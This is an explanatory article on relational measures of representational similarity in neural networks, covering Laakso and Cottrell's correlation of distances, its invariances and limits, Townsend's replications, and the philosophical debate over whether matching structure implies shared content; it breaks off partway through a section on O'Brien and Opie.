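# Relational measures of representational similarity in neural networks

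## What is the difference between comparing activations and comparing the relations among them?

A relational measure of representational similarity compares two neural networks by the pattern of distances or similarities among their internal responses to the same inputs. Suppose one network responds almost identically to photographs of a cat and a dog, and very differently to a photograph of a lorry. A relational measure shows whether the other network's responses have the same pattern, with cat and dog close together and the lorry far off. It can be computed without knowing which parts of the two networks correspond.

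Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed such a measure for artificial networks. They were answering the philosophical objection that nobody could establish whether two networks with different internal dimensions represent their inputs in the same way. Neuroscientists have since widely used the same idea under the name representational similarity analysis (RSA), and machine-learning researchers mostly use a close relative, centered kernel alignment (CKA).

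### Units, layers and the representation matrix

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the total, and passes on the result. This result is the unit's activation for a given input to the network. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs suit the task. Two training runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights, even when the network design and training data are the same.

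The resulting networks may still perform alike. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starting points, and each classified between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the validation images correctly. These similar scores don't show whether the networks learned the same internal features or quite different ones.

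Researchers run a fixed set of inputs through each network and record every activation in a chosen layer. With n inputs and p units, this gives a table of n rows and p columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines this matrix as the layer's representation. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to read it. Each column records one unit's activity across all the inputs, while each row records the whole layer's response to one input and can be treated as a point in a space with p dimensions, one per unit. The distance between two inputs is then the straight-line distance between their points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in activation at each unit.

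### Why activation values do not compare directly

An absolute comparison of two representations subtracts one activation matrix from the other, entry by entry, and measures the difference. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, see no reason to expect the result to be meaningful, even for two layers of the same size. Each column holds the activations of one unit, and the order of the units is arbitrary. If someone shuffles the units of a layer and shuffles the outgoing weights to match, the network still computes the same function. Since training starts from random weights, a given feature is no more likely to end up in unit 7 than in unit 3,000. Subtracting column 7 of one network from column 7 of another therefore compares two units that share only their position in the matrix.

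Activation matrices often can't be subtracted from one another because they have different numbers of columns. Among language models with public weights, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists layer widths of 4,096 units for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 8,192 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 16,384 for the largest Llama 3.1.

Scale is a further obstacle to comparing activations directly. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the average length of the activation vector (the distance of a row from the origin) in four small models. It was about 13 in LLaMA-1B, 137 in DeepSeek-1.5B, 567 in Qwen-1.7B and 6,420 in Gemma-1B, a difference of a factor of nearly 500 between models of roughly the same size. Scale also changes within a single model. Over the five layers that *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examined, average length grew by a factor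 of 3.1 in GPT-J and 8.8 in Llama.

Some of this variation does not affect what the network does. A common type of unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying everything that comes into such a unit by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its activations ten times larger without changing the network's outputs. Theiss and colleagues catalogue a family of such changes, including some that add units without altering the function the network computes.

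### Three strategies

One response is to match the individual units of two networks before comparing them. Li and colleagues correlated the activations of each unit in one network with those of each unit in another, over the same images, and paired the units that correlated best. Correlation solves the scale problem, and pairing solves the order problem. Some units had a nearly perfect counterpart in the other network, but others had best correlations of only around 0.3. The researchers suggested one reason, which is that two networks may devote different numbers of units to the same material. If one network represents human faces with six units and the other with five, one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner, although both networks capture the same variation among faces.

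Later work on language models found that well-matched units are a small minority. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small. They counted a unit as universal if its best correlation with a unit in another copy was more than 0.5 higher than its best correlation after that copy's units were randomly mixed. Just under 6 per cent of units met this threshold at the last checkpoint, compared with 11 per cent at a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4 per cent at 0.6. When they switched off the universal units, the model's predictions changed far more than when they switched off all the others. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied language models of up to 30 billion parameters and found that a tenfold increase in units brings only about a threefold to fivefold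 increase in matches, so the matched share shrinks as models grow. A comparison confined to matched units therefore leaves out most of the layer.

The second strategy allows for the possibility that the two networks use different coordinates. It fits a transformation from one representation to the other, then measures the difference that remains. These methods differ in which transformations they permit. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) treats one-to-one matching of units as the strictest case, since it allows only reordering. The Procrustes method allows any rotation or reflection and finds the one that brings the two sets of points closest together. Linear regression allows each unit of one network to be any weighted sum of the units of the other. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) transforms both representations to find the weighted sums that correlate best.

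A more flexible method finds a match more easily, so a match implies less. Regression can also succeed in predicting network B from network A but fail in the reverse direction. In *Mind over metrics*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Alex Williams explains that a high regression score means one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high score on a geometric measure means the two organise that information in the same way.

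A relational measure compares two networks without fitting anything. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes first measuring the similarity between every pair of inputs within each network, then comparing the two sets of similarities. For n inputs, each network yields an n-by-n table, whatever the width of its layer. Layers of 4,096 and 16,384 units therefore yield tables of the same size, with the entry for cat and dog in the same place in both. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that neuroscientists can directly compare a table from an animal's brain with one from a layer of an artificial network because no unit appears in either table.

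We still have to choose which relation to record and how to compare the tables. Laakso and Cottrell recorded distances and took the Pearson correlation between the two networks' lists. CKA records dot products instead. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) keep only the order of the distances and count how often the two networks agree on comparisons such as "a is closer to b than to c".

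Fitting a transformation and comparing relations are more closely related than they seem. Harvey and colleagues point out that two representations have identical tables of distances if and only if some combination of shift, rotation and reflection maps one exactly onto the other. The two approaches therefore identify the same perfect matches, but they can give different measures of how far apart two imperfectly matched representations are.

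### An example with three inputs

Three inputs, a, b and c, are enough to illustrate this. Networks X and Z have two units in the layer of interest, and network Y has three.

| Network | a | b | c | Distance ab | Distance ac | Distance bc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Y | (10, 10, 1) | (10, 16, 1) | (2, 10, 1) | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Z | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 3) | 4 | 3 | 5 |

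X and Z have nearly the same values. They differ in two entries, by 1 each, so the straight-line distance between the two matrices is about 1.4. X and Y have no entry in common, and one cannot be subtracted from the other because Y has a third unit. If we drop that unit, which outputs 1 for every input, the distance between X and Y is about 23.

Comparing the distances gives the opposite result. Every distance in Y is double the corresponding distance in X. The first step in correlating the lists of distances is to subtract each list's average from its entries, which leaves −1, 0, 1 for X, −2, 0, 2 for Y and 0, −1, 1 for Z. Y's list is still double X's, so their correlation is 1. For X and Z, multiplying the lists item by item and adding the products gives 1. Dividing this by the product of the lists' vector lengths, √2 × √2 = 2, gives a correlation of 0.5.

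The score for X and Z is lower because the input nearest to a is b in X but c in Z. In both networks the three points form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, so an observer who did not know which corner was which would call the triangles identical. Although a relational measure does not require units to be matched across networks, it does therefore require inputs to be matched, so that row 2, for example, is the response to the same input in both matrices.

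The similarity score for X and Z also depends heavily on the measure used. When both are centred on their averages and Z is rotated or reflected to fit X as closely as possible, the cosine of the angle between the two matrices is 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The pair scores two-thirds on the triplet index of Soares and colleagues, because the networks disagree about which input is nearest to a but agree about which is nearest to b and to c. The correlation of distances is only 0.5, because it first removes the average distance, which the two networks share, and compares only the variation around it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) states the general rule that a rise in one score does not imply agreement in every aspect of the geometry, so a reader has to know which relations the measure preserves. The scores also vary this much because the example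 has only three distances. With 1,000 inputs there would be 499,500, and swapping a single pair of neighbours would hardly change any of the scores.

### Invariance

Y is X rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, doubled in size, shifted by 10 along both axes, and given a third unit with a constant output. None of these steps lowers the correlation of distances, a property called invariance. A measure is invariant to a kind of transformation if applying any transformation of that kind to either representation leaves the score unchanged. Choosing a measure's invariances means deciding which representations count as the same, because, as Klabunde and colleagues note, no measure can distinguish two representations that differ only by a transformation to which it is invariant.

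Five kinds of transformation matter most. In the table, R is the representation matrix.

| Transformation | Effect on R | Distances between inputs | Ratios between distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering of units | shuffles the columns | unchanged | unchanged |
| Rotation or reflection | R becomes RQ, where QᵀQ is the identity matrix | unchanged | unchanged |
| Translation | adds the same vector to every row | unchanged | unchanged |
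| Uniform scaling | multiplies every entry by one positive number | all multiplied by that number | unchanged |
| Invertible linear transformation | R becomes RA, for any matrix A that has an inverse | generally change | generally change |

Rotations, reflections and reorderings of units are all orthogonal transformations, which preserve both distances and dot products. Translation preserves distances but can change dot products, so measures that use dot products usually begin by subtracting each unit's average, which centres both representations at the same point.

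The last row of the table has caused the most disagreement. An invertible linear transformation may stretch some directions and squeeze others, as long as it flattens none completely. CCA is invariant to these transformations. Kornblith and colleagues credit 2017 work by Maithra Raghu and others with a respectable argument for disregarding such transformations. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so an opposite change in its weights could undo any of them and leave the network's output the same.

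In the three-input example, stretching X's first unit by 4/3 and shrinking its second to 3/4 of its size turns X into Z. A measure invariant to invertible linear transformations must therefore give X and Z a perfect score, even though the input nearest to a is different in each. If the measure also ignores translation, it gives a perfect score to every pair of two-unit networks whose three points don't lie on one line, because some such transformation carries any three of these points to any other three. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and no row of the matrix is a weighted sum of the others, a measure invariant to invertible linear transformations gives every such representation the same score. They also argued that the amount of stretching in each direction carries information, since separately trained networks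 tend to share the directions in which activations vary most. They concluded that a measure should be invariant to orthogonal transformations and uniform scaling, but not to all invertible linear transformations.

That seems the better choice for comparing geometry, but a relational score can still drop when two networks compute the same function. The ReLU change described above, in which one unit grows tenfold and its outgoing weights shrink to compensate, can have this effect because it stretches a single direction and so alters the distances between inputs.

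A relational measure that "ignores absolute values" is unaffected by position, orientation and overall scale. Laakso and Cottrell removed the effects of position and orientation by using distances, and the effect of scale by correlating them. Relative distances still matter, so the score falls if a and b are close together in one network and far apart in the other, compared with the remaining pairs. The Pearson correlation is also unaffected by adding a constant to every distance. The distances 3, 4, 5 correlate perfectly with 13, 14, 15, although the longest side of the first triangle is two-thirds longer than the shortest and the sides of the second are nearly equal.

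## What did Laakso and Cottrell measure, and what did they find?

Laakso and Cottrell devised the correlation of distances to answer an argument about meaning. In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed that points close together in a network's activation space, which has one dimension per unit, have similar meanings. On this view, if the points for "dog" and "wolf" are close together and the point for "lightbulb" is far away, the network represents dogs and wolves as similar and lightbulbs as different.

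Laakso and Cottrell found the view attractive because it would explain why people largely agree about which things are similar, why they recognise a word faster when it follows a related one, and why they consider some members of a category better examples than others.

### Fodor and Lepore's challenge

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the proposal, which they called state-space semantics, in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). If a point gets its meaning from its position among all the other points, what you mean by "dog" depends on what you mean by "lightbulb" and by everything else. Philosophers call this semantic holism. Fodor and Lepore objected that it would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible.

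Laakso and Cottrell reconstruct the argument as a combination of two claims. The first is that relations within a space fix the meanings of its points, and the second is that nobody could ever determine whether two spaces contain the same, or even similar, relations. They accepted the first claim and set out to refute the second.

Comparing two networks' representational spaces looked hopeless because it seemed to require matching their dimensions. Townsend (2023) explains in *Representation in Neural Networks* that Churchland's early examples encouraged this reading, since each axis stood for some property of the input, such as the amount of light in one band of wavelengths. To decide whether your space and mine are the same, we would then have to decide whether your axes mean the same as mine. Fodor and Lepore objected that this was "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again".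 The problem is worse when two networks have different numbers of units, because some axes in the larger network have no counterpart in the smaller one.

Laakso and Cottrell replied that the axes need not match. If nearness carries meaning, then points in two spaces represent the same thing when they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their own space, even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions. Churchland adopted their measure in 1998. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* credits it with meeting the objection about networks of different design. But Fodor and Lepore had also argued that no measure of similarity could do everything a theory of meaning must do, and later philosophical replies pursued that point.

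### From cluster trees to a correlation

Researchers could already display distance relations without referring to axes by using cluster analysis, which repeatedly joins the closest points or groups and shows the result as a tree. In 1987, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had used it on NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. In the resulting tree, the hard "c" was next to "k", and the highest branches separated vowels from consonants, much as human listeners would.

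One could draw such a tree for each of two networks and look for a resemblance. Laakso and Cottrell had no quarrel with this as a rough check, but it yields no number, and they knew of no accepted way to measure rigorously how similar two trees are. They therefore went back to the distances from which the trees are built:

1. Present the same m stimuli to both networks, record the activations in the chosen layer, and label each point with the stimulus that produced it.
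2. Within each network, compute the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between every pair of points. This gives m(m − 1)/2 distances per network.
3. List the distances from both networks in the same order of pairs.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists.

If d is a distance in one network, e is the distance between the same two stimuli in the other, and d̄ and ē are the averages of the two lists, the score is

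r = Σ(d − d̄)(e − ē) / √[Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(e − ē)²],

where each sum runs over all the pairs.

### Four ways to encode a colour

In their first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort colours into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They took 627 colour samples from a database that recorded how strongly each sample reflected light at 61 wavelengths, and they kept roughly every fifth reading. They then encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sensory systems of four "species".

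| Encoding | Input units | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | twelve light readings, each scaled to a number between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | 96 | the same readings, each written as eight binary digits |
| Gaussian | 60 | the same readings, each spread as a bump of activity over five units |
| Sequential | 3 | the three digits of the sample's position in the list, from 001 to 627 |

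The sequential encoding contains no light readings, but a sample's number still carries some information about its category because the database listed the samples by colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on. This information is in an awkward form, because the encoding places sample 245 as far from sample 345 as from sample 244. In each case, a single digit differs by one.

Every network had three hidden units between the input and output layers, and five output units, one per colour. Laakso and Cottrell trained each network on 523 samples for up to 10,000 cycles, stopping earlier if the error on the other 104 samples stopped falling. For each encoding, they trained five networks from different random initial weights. They then computed the distance between the hidden-layer responses to every pair of the 627 samples, which gave 196,251 distances per network, and correlated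 each network's distances with every other network's.

Networks trained on the same encoding all correlated above 0.87. Those trained on the real, binary and Gaussian encodings also correlated with one another above 0.8. Their correlations with networks trained on the sequential encoding were somewhat lower.

The agreement across encodings is less surprising given how similar some of the encodings already were. Laakso and Cottrell expected the encodings to differ, but when they applied their measure to the inputs, they found a correlation of nearly 1 between the real and Gaussian encodings. These two used different numbers of input units but had almost the same pattern of distances between inputs. The binary encoding is a better test because it correlated at only about 0.6 with the other two. The sequential encoding is the best test because its distances were almost unrelated to those in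 the other three, so any strong agreement in the hidden layer had to arise through training.

### Networks of different widths

In the second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. They dropped the binary and Gaussian encodings because they were too similar to the real encoding. They kept the real encoding, now using all 61 light readings, and a variation on the sequential encoding. They also shuffled the samples before each pass through the training data. They trained every network for at least 500 passes, then stopped once the error on held-out samples had not improved for 50 passes.

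Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Townsend later trained colour networks with two hidden units successfully, so the failure probably reflects the training method more than any hard limit. The networks with 3 to 10 hidden units produced these average correlations:

| Comparison | Real encoding | Sequential encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of networks with different widths | 0.934 | 0.934 |
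| Hidden layer and the network's own inputs | 0.232 | 0.333 |

The low correlations with the inputs matter because networks that merely copied their inputs into the hidden layer would all agree with one another. These networks had substantially rearranged the colours, and those trained on the same encoding had done so in nearly the same way. Ten further networks per encoding, all with five hidden units but different starting weights, correlated at 0.929 for the real encoding and 0.944 for the sequential one.

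Between the two encodings, however, the hidden layers correlated at only about 0.3.

That figure fits badly with the paper's conclusion that the measure captures similarity of internal representations regardless of how inputs are encoded, and that individuals with different sensory organs "may represent the world in similar ways". The conclusion holds in the sense that the formula can be applied to any two networks that received the same stimuli. As a claim about what networks learn, however, it rests on the first experiment, and the second counts against it. In the second, two groups of networks learned to sort the same samples into the same five colours, but their internal arrangements had little in common.

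Laakso and Cottrell thought the reduced training was the most likely cause of the lower correlation. This is plausible, because training could now end soon after 500 passes, but they did not train the same networks for longer to see whether the correlation rose. They had also changed the number of light readings, the sequential code and the order of presentation, and any of these might have contributed.

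### How much do shared labels explain?

Longer training could raise the score simply because the networks learn the same labels, which has little to do with how they represent colour. A network that classifies its inputs well tends to group each category into a cluster, away from the others. Two such networks trained on the same labels will therefore both place reds close together and far from greens.

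To see how much this contributes, suppose two networks each sort 625 samples into five colours, with 125 samples per colour. In the extreme case, each colour's samples fall on a single point, and the five points are all 1 unit apart. Of the 195,000 pairs of samples, 38,750 have the same colour and a distance of 0, while the other 156,250 have a distance of 1. The two networks' lists of distances are identical, so they correlate at exactly 1. But neither network represents red as closer to purple than to green, so the score shows only that they sorted the samples into the same groups.

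Real clusters are looser than this. Suppose that the distances in each network scatter around 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of s, and that the scatter in one network is unrelated to the scatter in the other. Same-colour pairs make up a share p = 0.199 of the total, so the contrast between same-colour and different-colour pairs contributes a variance of p(1 − p) = 0.159. The expected correlation is then

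r = 0.159 / (0.159 + s²).

The networks correlate at 0.94 with s = 0.1 and at 0.80 with s = 0.2. These values span most of the range that Laakso and Cottrell reported as evidence of similar representation.

At most four points can be equally far apart in three dimensions, so the five clusters in the first experiment's networks could not have had exactly this arrangement, but equal spacing isn't essential. Training tends to push activations towards the edges and corners of the activation space, as Townsend observed in colour networks with two and three hidden units. Suppose two networks each place their five clusters on one corner of a cube, the three corners next to it and the corner diagonally opposite it, and assign colours to those corners at random. The correlation between the two networks' distances will average 0.87 over all pairs of samples, but zero if we use only the ten distances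 between clusters.

The networks in the first experiment could therefore have scored highly even if they agreed on which samples were red but disagreed completely on which colours resemble red. Laakso and Cottrell presented their result as one about individuals who categorise their inputs in the same way, and they noted that the cluster trees grouped colours much as people would. But a high correlation over all pairs is not enough to support their further claim that networks of the same "species" reach "essentially identical" structures.

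By the same reasoning, the low correlation of 0.3 between the two groups makes the high correlation within them more impressive. If two networks have only their labels in common, their correlation equals √(A × B), where A and B are the shares of the variation in each network's distances that the same-colour contrast explains. A correlation of 0.3 makes the product 0.09, so at least one of the shares can be no larger than 0.3, unless the remaining variation in the two networks ran in opposite directions. In at least one group, therefore, the colours had not yet formed tight, well-separated clusters, as one would expect after too little training. But networks within each group correlated at about 0.93, and in that group the labels cannot account for most of the agreement. The rest must come from the inputs the networks shared and from the similar ways in which training transformed those inputs.

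### The 2000 paper

Laakso and Cottrell published a second account in 2000 that presented the procedure as a way to measure sameness of content. They argued that a theory of mind based on neural networks needs a measure like this if it is to allow people with differently wired brains to have thoughts with the same content.

Later descriptions disagree about which statistic they used. Townsend describes it as the Pearson correlation, as in 1998. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, describes a comparison of rank orders, which lists each network's pairs from closest to most distant and uses only their order. The choice affects how much shared labels can inflate a score. In the colour example, an ordinary rank correlation between two networks that agree only on the labels would be about 0.48, however tight the clusters, because the order of the pairs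 within each group would still be random. Other statistics based on order would give different values.

Shea also reports that Laakso and Cottrell restricted the measure to networks that give the same outputs for the same samples. This restriction kept their claims about meaning cautious, but it also guarantees that the compared networks share their labels.

Shea thought that networks trained on the same task are not bound to score highly. He noted that networks with one or two hidden units did not score highly. This is weak evidence, because those networks had failed to learn the task, and the worry is about networks that succeed. He also cited work by Michael Dawson and others in which networks trained on the same task arrived at quite different arrangements. But those researchers did not use Laakso and Cottrell's measure, so their networks might still have scored highly on it.

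### Comparing category averages

In a philosophy thesis at the University of Adelaide, Townsend repeated Laakso and Cottrell's experiments, got similar results, and then separated the agreement between networks that comes from labels from other kinds of agreement. Townsend did this by correlating distances at three levels. The first correlation uses all the points, as before. The second uses only the average of each category, which removes the contrast between same-category and different-category pairs. The third uses only pairs within a category, and shows whether, for example, two networks represent the same photographs of one person as most alike.

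Townsend first trained networks to identify people in photographs, using one set with 8 images each of 10 people (the CAFE set) and another with 11 images each of 15 people (the Yale set). For each set, 20 networks had 80 hidden units and 105 had between 5 and 25, with five networks of each size. Every group averaged between 91 and 99 per cent accuracy on images held back from training.

A later set of networks classified colour samples, including the 627 that Laakso and Cottrell had used, by hue, lightness or saturation. The hue and lightness networks had between 2 and 25 hidden units, and the saturation networks had between 5 and 25. The table gives the average correlation over all pairs of networks in each group.

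| Task and hidden units | All points | Category averages | Within categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CAFE), 80 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Faces (Yale), 80 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Faces (CAFE), 5–25 | 0.83 | 0.07 | below 0.1 |
| Faces (Yale), 5–25 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Hue, 2–25 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Lightness, 2–25 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Saturation, 5–25 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The small face networks behave almost exactly as the calculation about shared labels predicts. They have almost nothing in common in how they arrange the people relative to one another, yet over all images they correlate at 0.83 on the CAFE photographs and 0.74 on the Yale photographs. The calculation also accounts for most of the gap between these two figures. In the CAFE set, 8.9 per cent of pairs show the same person, compared with 6.1 per cent in the Yale set. The amount of scatter that gives a correlation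 of 0.83 with the CAFE proportion gives 0.78 with the Yale proportion.

Churchland had suggested a different measure, which compares the lengths of the lines that join category averages. If two averages lie a distance AB apart in one network and A′B′ in the other, the score is 1 minus the average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′) over all the lines, with an optional correction for overall scale. Townsend found that the small face networks scored 0.94 and 0.93 on this measure, although their category averages correlated at only 0.07.

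Townsend took the discrepancy as a reason to prefer the correlation, which is more sensitive to the pattern of differences among distances. But the two results are compatible. A score of 0.94 means that corresponding lines differ by about 12 per cent of their average length. If the lengths differ so little between networks and are still uncorrelated, the lines within each network must be roughly the same length. The small networks had apparently placed the people at almost equal distances from one another, which is enough to tell them apart, and the slight variations in distance were different in each network.

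With 80 hidden units, the category averages correlated at about 0.8, so the larger networks also agreed on which people were most alike, even though nobody had trained them to. Townsend suggests that the smaller networks may have lacked the capacity to encode such relations. However, the small networks had many different widths, while the larger ones all had 80 units. This variation in width is unlikely to explain the difference by itself, because the colour networks varied just as much and their category averages correlated above 0.9.

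It isn't clear whether the larger face networks had anything in common that a person would recognise. Townsend ranked the people in each set by their distance from one individual in a sample network, and doubted that human observers would rank them the same way.

Laakso and Cottrell had varied the inputs while keeping the labels the same. Townsend added a control they had lacked by training colour networks on the same inputs with different labels. On the original 627 samples, networks that classified hue correlated at 0.17 with those that classified lightness and 0.57 with those that classified saturation, while the lightness and saturation networks correlated at 0.33. Networks trained on the same task had correlated at between 0.81 and 0.96. The arrangement of the hidden layer therefore depends heavily on the training task, even when the inputs are identical.

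Category averages do not require matching samples, so Townsend could also compare networks that had learned partly different categories from different data. A second database held 1,269 colour samples, each with 421 light readings, in ten hues instead of five. For the five hues in both databases, the averages in the two groups of networks correlated at 0.90. Neuroscientists who use RSA often compare stimulus categories in a similar way.

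Finally, Townsend compared the category averages with the Munsell colour system, which places hues around a circle and lightness along a line according to how people judge them. The correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 across the three tasks and both databases. The networks had not simply learned the circle from their labels, because each hue had its own output unit during training and there was no information in the labels about which hues were neighbours, such as yellow and green. They may have got much of it from the light readings, since the distances between the category averages of the inputs already correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with the distances in the hidden layer.

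## Does matching structure show that two networks represent the same things?

Townsend's colour networks placed yellow near green, as people do, and the distances among their activations had much the same pattern as human judgements of colour. This does not by itself show that a network's response to a yellow sample is about yellow, or that two networks' responses are about the same colour. *What the hell is a representation anyway*, a forum post on interpreting AI systems, distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the part of the network that does the representing, from its content, the thing outside the network that it represents. Correlating distances compares vehicles. Whether it also compares contents depends on what gives a vehicle its content, which philosophers have disagreed about.

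### Churchland's argument

Churchland used Laakso and Cottrell's measure to defend his theory in *Conceptual Similarity across Sensory and Neural Diversity* (1998). As Townsend explains, the average of a network's responses to dogs would serve as its prototype of a dog, and points farther from that average would represent less typical dogs. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What a point represents depends on its distances from the other meaningful points in its space.
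2. The correlation of distances shows how far two networks agree on those distances, even if they differ in their inputs, connections and number of units.
3. Two networks that differ in all these ways can therefore have similar contents, and the correlation measures how similar they are.

Churchland called this "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore. The second premise is mathematically correct, provided the experimenter knows which stimulus produced each point. The dispute is mostly about whether distances determine content at all.

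### Fodor and Lepore's reply

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. In a semantic space, each axis stands for a property such as hardness, and the position of a concept reflects what the thinker believes about the thing in question. In a neural space, each axis is the activity of one neuron. Their argument can be set out like this:

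1. The 1992 challenge asked how people with different semantic spaces, and so different beliefs, could have similar concepts.
2. Laakso and Cottrell's method compares neural spaces that have different numbers of neurons.
3. Similarity between neural states does not guarantee similarity between their contents.
4. The method therefore leaves the challenge unanswered.

They added that physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, would not help Churchland. It implies that two brains in exactly the same physical state have the same thoughts, but implies nothing about two brains whose states merely correspond under some mapping.

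Fodor and Lepore also offered a counterexample, retold here with two people, Ann and Ben. Ann's semantic space has three axes, for hardness, colour and weight. Ben's space has the same three, and he places rocks where Ann does on each. But his space also has a fourth axis, for animacy, and he thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. Ann's space fits inside Ben's, yet it would be odd to say they have the same concept of a rock.

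This is a good objection to comparing only the part of the space that Ann and Ben share, which is what Fodor and Lepore take Churchland to propose. It is less effective against the correlation of distances, which takes every axis into account. Suppose that in Ann's space a rock is 1 unit from a brick and 2 units from a pillow, in directions at right angles to each other, so the brick and pillow are about 2.24 units apart. Ben's space is the same, except that he places rocks 3 units higher than bricks and pillows on the animacy axis. His distances are then 3.16 from rock to brick, 3.61 from rock to pillow and 2.24 from brick to pillow. The correlation between his distances and Ann's is −0.37, so the measure registers their disagreement.

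This reply doesn't refute the third premise, because the example assumes that distances in the space reflect beliefs. Churchland's first premise would link neural distances to content, but Fodor and Lepore complained that he had given no argument for it. They also pointed out that a neural state's effects depend on what surrounds it. A pattern of activity that makes an animal flee might not do so if the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, were part of a larger brain.

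Their other objection was that similarity of content, even if it could be measured, would be of little use to a theory of meaning. Such a theory should specify when a sentence is true. "Nixon is dead" is true only if Nixon is dead, and his being comatose on his deathbed, though similar, would not make it true. The theory should also explain behaviour, which often depends on small differences. A landscape with a tiger in it may look very like one without. Things are always similar in some respect, and the respect in which they are similar can matter a great deal.

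Researchers who only want to know whether two networks arrange their inputs alike don't need a theory of truth, so they can accept these arguments and continue their work. But the arguments do count against reading a correlation of 0.93 as "93 per cent the same meaning".

### Concepts and everything else one knows

Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, draws a further difficulty from Fodor and Lepore's reply. Churchland's view is a form of semantic holism, so it lets us compare two whole spaces but not one network's concept of a dog with another's. In practice, a researcher could correlate just the distances from "dog" to the other stimuli in each network, but this assumes that the networks' representations of those stimuli already correspond.

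In 2003, Francisco Calvo Garzón argued that Churchland still had no answer to the problem of collateral information, which arises because people know different things about whatever they are thinking of. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on connectionism gives the example of the concept of a grandmother. Your grandmother and mine differ in name, appearance, age and character. If everything we know about our grandmothers affects where the concept lies in our activation spaces, the two positions will differ greatly. By a measure based on position, we would then have different concepts, although we plainly understand each other when we use the word.

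Laakso and Cottrell's experiments could not settle this, because all their networks learned from the same samples with the same labels and had little chance to acquire different background knowledge. Their method also lets researchers choose the stimuli, which makes a high score easier to obtain but means that the score applies only to those stimuli. For example, two people might agree closely about a set of common animals but disagree about their grandmothers.

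### Shea: clusters and their history

One way out is to stop asking distances to fix content by themselves. Shea proposed that the vehicles in a trained network are clusters of points, and that a cluster gets its content from the samples that produce it. The argument starts from the fact that networks can often classify samples they have never received before:

1. New samples that a network classifies correctly often fall into the same hidden-layer clusters as its training samples.
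2. This is unlikely to be luck, so the new samples probably share some property with the training samples in that cluster, and the property is relevant to the task.
3. The best explanation of the network's success is that the cluster keeps track of this property.
4. The cluster therefore represents the current sample as having the property.

Shea gives the example of a network that learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks, then failed on a new batch. In the original batch, the photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning and those without tanks in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the difference in light. On Shea's account, the training samples determine which property a cluster represents, so what a network represents depends partly on its history. The account also allows for misrepresentation, which occurs when a new sample lands in a cluster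 but lacks the property common to the training samples there.

Shea and Churchland would disagree about some of the networks in Townsend's study. The small face networks identified people accurately but differed widely in which people they treated as most alike. Churchland ties content to relative position, so on his view the networks represented the people quite differently. For Shea, a cluster that tracks one person in network A can have the same content as a cluster that tracks that person in network B, wherever the two clusters lie. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argues that anyone who attributes content to such a network should be explicit about its vehicle, the thing that bears the content. This case shows why, because the same measurements support opposite conclusions depending on whether the vehicle is a cluster or a whole arrangement of clusters.

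### O'Brien and Opie: resemblance to the world

O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, kept the emphasis on structure but looked for a match with something outside the network. A map represents a city because distances on the paper correspond to distances between streets, and they thought that a network's activation patterns could represent in a similar way. The argument, as Townsend describes their position, goes like this:

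1. One system can resemble another by having the same pattern of relations, even if the two have no other properties in common.
2. In a trained network, the similarities and differences among activation patterns reflect similarities and differences among the things the network deals with.
3. Content depends on this kind of resemblance.
4. The activation patterns therefore represent those things.

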